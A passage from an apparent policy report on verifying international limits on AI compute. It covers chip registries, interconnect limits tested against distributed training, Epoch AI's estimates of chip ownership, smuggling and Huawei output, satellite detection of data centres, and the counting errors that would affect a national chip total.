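A chip registry would record who owns each chip and when it changes hands. It would work well against split clusters because splitting a cluster wastes computing power, so an evader needs more chips than an honest developer. To check a chip's location, servers in known places would send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. If thousands of chips stopped replying, regulators would know that something was wrong. However, many existing chips can't be checked this way, and an evader could combine them with newer ones.

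Every site needs people to install and repair its hardware, and a whistleblower programme could reward any of them for reporting it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties to people who report financial crimes. The Senate has passed a bill that would create a similar programme for chip smuggling. Such rewards are less useful against a state that can keep its staff quiet.

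In a challenge inspection, inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice, and evidence they find there may lead them to other sites. But methods like Google's let the remaining sites continue when some go offline, so Rahman advises inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time.

Rahman advises against monitoring internet traffic. A run of more than 10^25 operations would need less than 40 megabits per second at each site, which is slower than the average US household connection, and encryption hides the content of the traffic.

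### Limits on the links between groups of chips

An interconnect limit, like the one around Scher and Thiergart's pods of 128 chips, is meant to let a company run models but not train large new ones. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this idea in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026), supervised by a MIRI researcher.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the traffic between two servers with two A100s each. During ordinary training, the servers exchanged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second. Traffic averaged about 10 kilobytes per second when they ran a text model, and peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second when they generated images. They therefore proposed a limit of 1 megabyte per second, which was enough for text, images and video.

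They then tried to get around the limit with DiLoCo, training an 8-billion-parameter model and exchanging data only every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitoring software still detected the run, because each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second.

This is encouraging, but the basic DiLoCo run exchanged its updates without heavy compression. At Covenant-72B's rate of compression, the whole run would have needed less than 1 gigabyte, which a link of 1 megabyte per second can carry in about 11 minutes. The limit might therefore not stop someone from training such a small model, though nobody has tested whether the model would still learn well with that much compression.

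Large models are harder to train over such slow links. In Rahman's simulation, even with heavy compression, cutting the bandwidth from 100 to 10 megabits per second raises the number of sites needed for 10^25 operations from 34 to 3,082, and the cost from $31 million to $2.8 billion. The proposed limit of 1 megabyte (8 megabits) per second is slightly stricter than the slower of those two speeds. This suggests that interconnect limits could be very effective where inspectors can enforce them, though they would do nothing about a secret site with an ordinary internet connection.

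Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge weaknesses in their prototype. The monitoring software runs on the owner's machines, so a dishonest owner could easily make it report false figures. It also checks traffic only every 15 seconds. The limit doesn't prevent training inside a single group of chips, so the groups have to be small. A real system would need tamper-resistant network equipment and tests on far more than four chips.

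### Are cluster limits losing their force?

Researchers disagree about how much this matters for policy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the assumption that advanced training takes place in large, identifiable data centres as "increasingly fragile". It compares splitting a training run among several cloud companies to splitting a bank deposit to avoid a reporting requirement. It warns that governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect the largest training runs if distributed training keeps improving. Import AI (2025) expects that better distributed training would let groups of smaller organisations compete with the owners of very large data centres.

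Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that such fears are overstated (*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*). They argue that only about a dozen companies own enough hardware to train the most advanced models, even across several sites. Governments can follow those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know which customers rent a lot of computing power. Building many data centres and connecting them with fibre would also be expensive and easy to notice.

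The fibre part of their argument is now weaker. Google needed only 2 to 5 gigabits per second to link its four regions, and Douillard notes that existing connections between data centres can provide that bandwidth. Rahman's tiny sites need no new cables.

Their argument about purchases is still convincing for the largest runs. The 4,706 sites in Rahman's last example need about 75,000 H100s, or 0.5 percent of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide in late 2025. Very few organisations could buy that many, and hardly any could do so unnoticed. But a run of 10^25 operations needs only 544 GH200s, and thousands of companies could afford the $1.6 million for a run of 10^24. Cluster limits are therefore still useful for tracking the most advanced developers, but much less effective at enforcing a low ceiling on training.

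Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its best answers, could further weaken limits on clusters. Most of the chips only generate answers, so they can work in small groups with slow connections. The INTELLECT-2 project trained a model with 32 billion parameters this way, using more than 800 separate machines. Generating the answers took four times as much computing as updating the model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test whether an interconnect limit would stop such a run.

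## Can a national total be verified?

A country can't get around a limit on its national total by splitting a cluster, but inspectors have to be able to check that total. They could count chips from the factory onward or find the buildings that house them. Researchers have tried both with public information, and so far they know much more about who owns the chips than about where they are.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, but had identified the facilities housing only 15 percent of them. (These are probably H100-equivalents rather than individual chips. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), 1 million H100-equivalents were about 5 percent of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million.)

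The 15 percent figure is already out of date. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the share at 46 percent on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. A research group with no power to inspect anything has therefore located roughly half of the world's AI hardware. The group concentrates on large sites and on the United States, so it hasn't yet looked for some of the rest.

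### Counting from the factory

A factory count is feasible because few companies make the essential parts. TSMC makes most advanced AI chips and dominates advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory in one unit. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a count in which inspectors would record each chip when the factory makes it, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm that it reaches a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse transfers to anywhere else, and any factory that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop production. The MIRI draft has similar articles on production, which would allow only monitored data centres to receive new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a system to be technically sufficient today,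 because in the worst case governments could halt the few factories involved.

Suppliers' records provide a second count. An NVIDIA Blackwell GPU has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a maker that reports a million GPUs should have bought about 8 million stacks, plus some for defective units. If the memory companies sold it 9 million, inspectors would want to know what happened to the extra million, enough for 125,000 more chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a similar comparison as a check on estimates of chip sales.

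Chips that are already in use are harder to count, because nobody tracked them from the factory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reconstructs their ownership by estimating sales, mainly from chipmakers' revenue, and then dividing the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Chips may start running in a data centre months after the chipmaker sells them, since its immediate customer may be a company that assembles servers.

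The method works best for the largest buyers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner, 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies as a group and 3.36 million to everyone else. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

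Even an honest count on this scale can be wrong. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had added about 1 million H100-equivalents to its world total. It had not properly subtracted Oracle's NVIDIA chips from the category of other owners.

A count also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a country's stock grew at that rate, a three-month-old count would miss about 20 percent of it. A treaty that capped the stock would remove this problem, but governments would have to make their first count while companies were still buying chips.

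### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the best recent estimate of smuggling. It estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power. The 90 percent confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the upper end, smuggled hardware would make up most of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But most smuggling probably goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of it is detected, and arrived at a median estimate of 530,000.

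The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells, which gives about 700,000 chips. The two results are reassuringly close, but both depend heavily on what journalists have found.

Earlier estimates were lower and also very uncertain. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that the data were probably unreliable. Its overall estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. A ChinaTalk analyst later estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the US government secretly has a credible estimate.

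Shipping documents reveal only a small part of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total, enough to buy about 430 H100s. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

Comparing two countries' trade figures can reveal more. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs offices can classify the same goods differently, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling, but inspectors could use it to decide where to look.

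Another good check is to compare the number of chips a company bought with the number counted during site visits. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, but NVIDIA catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference does not prove smuggling or show where the other roughly 50,000 GPUs are, so a treaty would need inspectors with the authority to ask.

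Smuggled chips would be less of a problem if China joined the treaty and wanted to comply. Selling them is legal in China, so the government could order companies to register them without anyone admitting a crime under Chinese law. But it would be difficult to convince other governments that the register was complete. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may have no formal records for outsiders to check, and that states may refuse to open military data centres that contain AI chips.

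### Chips made in China

Counting chips at the factory requires access to it, and China increasingly makes its own AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 output would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of NVIDIA's 23 million.

The estimate for 2026 adds up the chips that each source of memory could support:

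| Huawei chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably made in China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | High-bandwidth memory from old foreign stocks or smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

An inspector who counted only high-bandwidth memory would miss the 950PRs in the first row, which make up half of the chips. Each is about half as fast as an H100, so the inspector would miss roughly 380,000 H100-equivalents, or more than two fifths of Huawei's output. Records from the three big foreign memory companies would cover even fewer chips, because they would also leave out the 240,000 with Chinese memory.

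Production records can also give the right number of chips but the wrong recipient. TSMC presumably knew how many dies it had sold to Sophgo, but the dies ended up with Huawei.

Huawei relied on those dies through 2025. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that the stock would then run out, but that the Chinese foundry SMIC could make enough dies to replace it. Inspectors would have to count those dies at factories that answer to the government under inspection, rather than in Taiwan, where the United States has influence. Without access to SMIC and China's memory makers, foreign governments would have to estimate their output.

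An error in estimating Huawei's output has a small effect on a world total but a large one on China's. If smuggled chips made up a third of China's hardware at the end of 2025, its total stock was about 2 million H100-equivalents. A 20 percent error in Huawei's 2026 output would be 176,000 H100-equivalents, or almost 9 percent of that stock. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret factories for the best AI chips infeasible today because they would be too large and complex, so China is unlikely to have an advanced factory that nobody knows about.

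### Finding the buildings

AI data centres are easy to spot from above because they need a lot of cooling. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment around the buildings or on their roofs, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Permits also help, since local authorities usually require an air-quality permit for diesel generators, and the application may give their number and capacity, the address and the owner.

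The researchers then estimate how much power the computers can use:

Computing power draw = number of cooling units × capacity of each unit ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building. Epoch AI estimates that its figures for computers' power draw are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time.

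A site's power draw doesn't show how many chips it holds or how fast they are. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Chinese site with 170 megawatts and an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 in Tennessee has 946 megawatts and 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, or about two and a half times as much computing per megawatt. An inspector who assumed that Horinger's chips were as efficient as those in Colossus 2 would estimate that it had 200,000 H100-equivalents.

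When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site contains, it infers them from its estimates of what the owner has bought. The two ways of counting are therefore less independent than they seem, because a mistake about a company's purchases can lead to a mistake about what is in its buildings.

Smaller sites are harder to find, mostly because their cooling looks ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

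| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | How much it stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | A lot, since a building of about 2,000 square metres rarely has them |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Little, since hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Not at all, since 43 percent of US commercial buildings have similar units |

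Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection mostly works down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and gets much worse below that. The evidence for this figure is thin. It comes from a single test by Joshua Clymer of a program that recognises data centres. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a more determined search might find smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public research they reviewed. They also find that deliberate concealment makes detection harder at every size, so inspectors could not completely rule out even much larger hidden sites.

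Electricity records could narrow the search, because data centres use power steadily day and night while most commercial buildings don't. But at 10 megawatts, smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar patterns. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of over 10 gigawatts. At 0.1 megawatts, there are millions of comparable customers. Utilities would also have to share their records, which a government hiding data centres wouldn't allow.

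Scher and Thiergart cite a 1.6-fold annual growth in performance per watt. At that rate, a site just small enough to escape notice could hold four times as much computing power in three years. Tracking new chips would prevent this by keeping them out of undeclared sites, so governments have good reason to start early.

### Inspectors and informants

Satellites and sales records raise suspicions that people have to investigate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared computing follows the rules and checking that no computing is undeclared. It proposes six largely independent methods. Three would use technology in or around the chips, and the others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work.

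The three methods that rely on people could start soonest, since they need no new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A large site has builders, technicians and suppliers who might talk, but a small one may have only a few. Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to get around the technical methods until engineers have done much more research.

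*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, similarly judges that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. One is that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss, so inspectors would have to cover small sites as well as large ones.

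A national total avoids part of the problem both groups describe. To enforce a ban on certain training runs, inspectors must know what chips are computing, which may require access to secret models and code, whereas checking a total only requires knowing that the chips exist and what type they are. Inspectors would need serial numbers, seals and site visits for this, all of which are available now. Undeclared chips are just as hard to find in either case.

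The MIRI draft is meant to make that search smaller. Its consolidation articles would bring all but the smallest groups of chips into monitored data centres, where inspectors could keep count of them. If inspectors couldn't be sure what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Any chips outside the monitored sites would then either belong to a permitted small group or violate the treaty.

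The draft doesn't require owners to register a group of 16 H100s, so a national total would miss these chips. If there were 10,000 such groups, it would miss 160,000 H100s. A treaty with a national total would need either a register of small groups or an estimate of how many there are.

### Counting errors in a total of one million

Suppose a treaty allows a country 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than Colossus 2 alone has. The country declares 980,000, and inspectors work out how far the true total could exceed that. The error rates here are hypothetical, although the 5 percent for old chips matches the size of the error that Epoch AI corrected.

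| Item | Declared | Possible undercount | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips bought before the treaty | 600,000 | 30,000, if records are 5 percent too low | 3.0% |
| Chips tracked from the factory | 420,000 | 2,100, if tracking misses 0.5 percent | 0.2% |
| Chips reported as scrapped | −40,000 | 4,000, if a tenth still work | 0.4% |
| Undeclared sites | 0 | 20,000, if there are two sites of 10,000 | 2.0% |
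| Total | 980,000 | 56,100 | 5.6% |

The country could have as many as 1,036,100 H100-equivalents, 3.6 percent over the limit, without inspectors noticing. To be confident that the country was within the limit, they would have to require it to declare no more than about 944,000.

More than half of the possible error comes from chips bought before the treaty. That part would shrink as owners replaced old chips with tracked ones. Once no old chips remained, the possible undercount would be about 3 percent, mostly from undeclared sites.

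Satellite images would be too imprecise to verify a national total. If the country had 20 equally large sites and Epoch AI's errors were independent, the errors would partly cancel out, and there would be an 80 percent chance that the estimated total was within about 8 percent of the truth. If the researchers were wrong about which chips the country used, the errors would all be in the same direction and wouldn't cancel out. Images could still expose a large undeclared site.

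Whether 5.6 percent matters depends on the purpose of the limit. A country with 1,000,000 H100s could run 125,000 copies of a model that needs eight chips. An extra 56,100 H100s would add about 7,000 copies, which is unlikely to change the balance between rivals. But in one cluster, at half their peak 16-bit speed, those extra chips could perform 10^24 operations in about ten hours. An error that is small for a national total could therefore hide a very serious violation of a limit on clusters or training runs.

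Neither kind of limit would work with smuggling on the scale that Epoch AI estimates for China. If a third of a country's hardware were missing from its records, a declared total of 1,000,000 would mean a true total of 1,500,000.

Joint limits add work because inspectors need a total for each measure. If they know how many chips of each model a country has, they can look up the speed, memory and power, but they need to know the exact version. Huawei lists the 950DT with 144 gigabytes of memory, while Epoch AI assumes a version with 96 in its production estimate. Across 240,000 chips, the difference equals the memory of 144,000 H100s, although the total speed may be the same.

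### Is a national total the hardest limit to verify?

A national total requires inspectors to count all of a country's AI hardware, but whether that makes it the hardest limit to verify depends on how strict each limit is.

| | Per-chip limit | Limit of 16 H100s per cluster | National total of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors must know | The specifications of each model | Where every larger cluster is, and which chips are connected | How many chips of each model the country has |
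| Whether they need a national sum | No | No | Yes, for every limited measure |
| Effect of missing 17 connected H100s | None, if the model is legal | A violation goes unseen | An error of 0.0017% |
| Effect of missing a site with 10,000 | None, if the model is legal | A run of 10^24 operations could finish in just over two days | An error of 1% |

A per-chip limit is the easiest to check, since a laboratory can test samples and secret factories are unlikely.

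A national total is arguably easier to verify than a limit of 16 H100s per cluster, as long as governments accept some error. With a tolerance of 5 percent, inspectors could miss more than 2,900 clusters of 17 H100s and still have an accurate enough total. Each of those clusters would violate the cluster limit and be far too small for satellites to find. To enforce the cluster limit, inspectors would also have to check how the chips were connected, which makes no difference to a total.

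If the cluster limit is high, though, it is easier to verify than a national total. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, so inspectors would have a good chance of finding it from satellite images and power data. They could enforce a limit of that size without knowing how many chips were in small sites or agreeing on the number of old or smuggled chips, both of which a national total would require.

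A total is also harder to verify for a country with little hardware. If a country had the Diffusion Rule's standard allocation of about 50,000 H100-equivalents, one undeclared site with 10,000 would be a 20 percent error. Most such countries import all their advanced chips, so inspectors could rely on suppliers' export records if the chips stayed where the suppliers sent them. China has much more hardware, but it also makes its own chips and has a large stock of smuggled ones, so inspectors would need its cooperation to get a reliable total.
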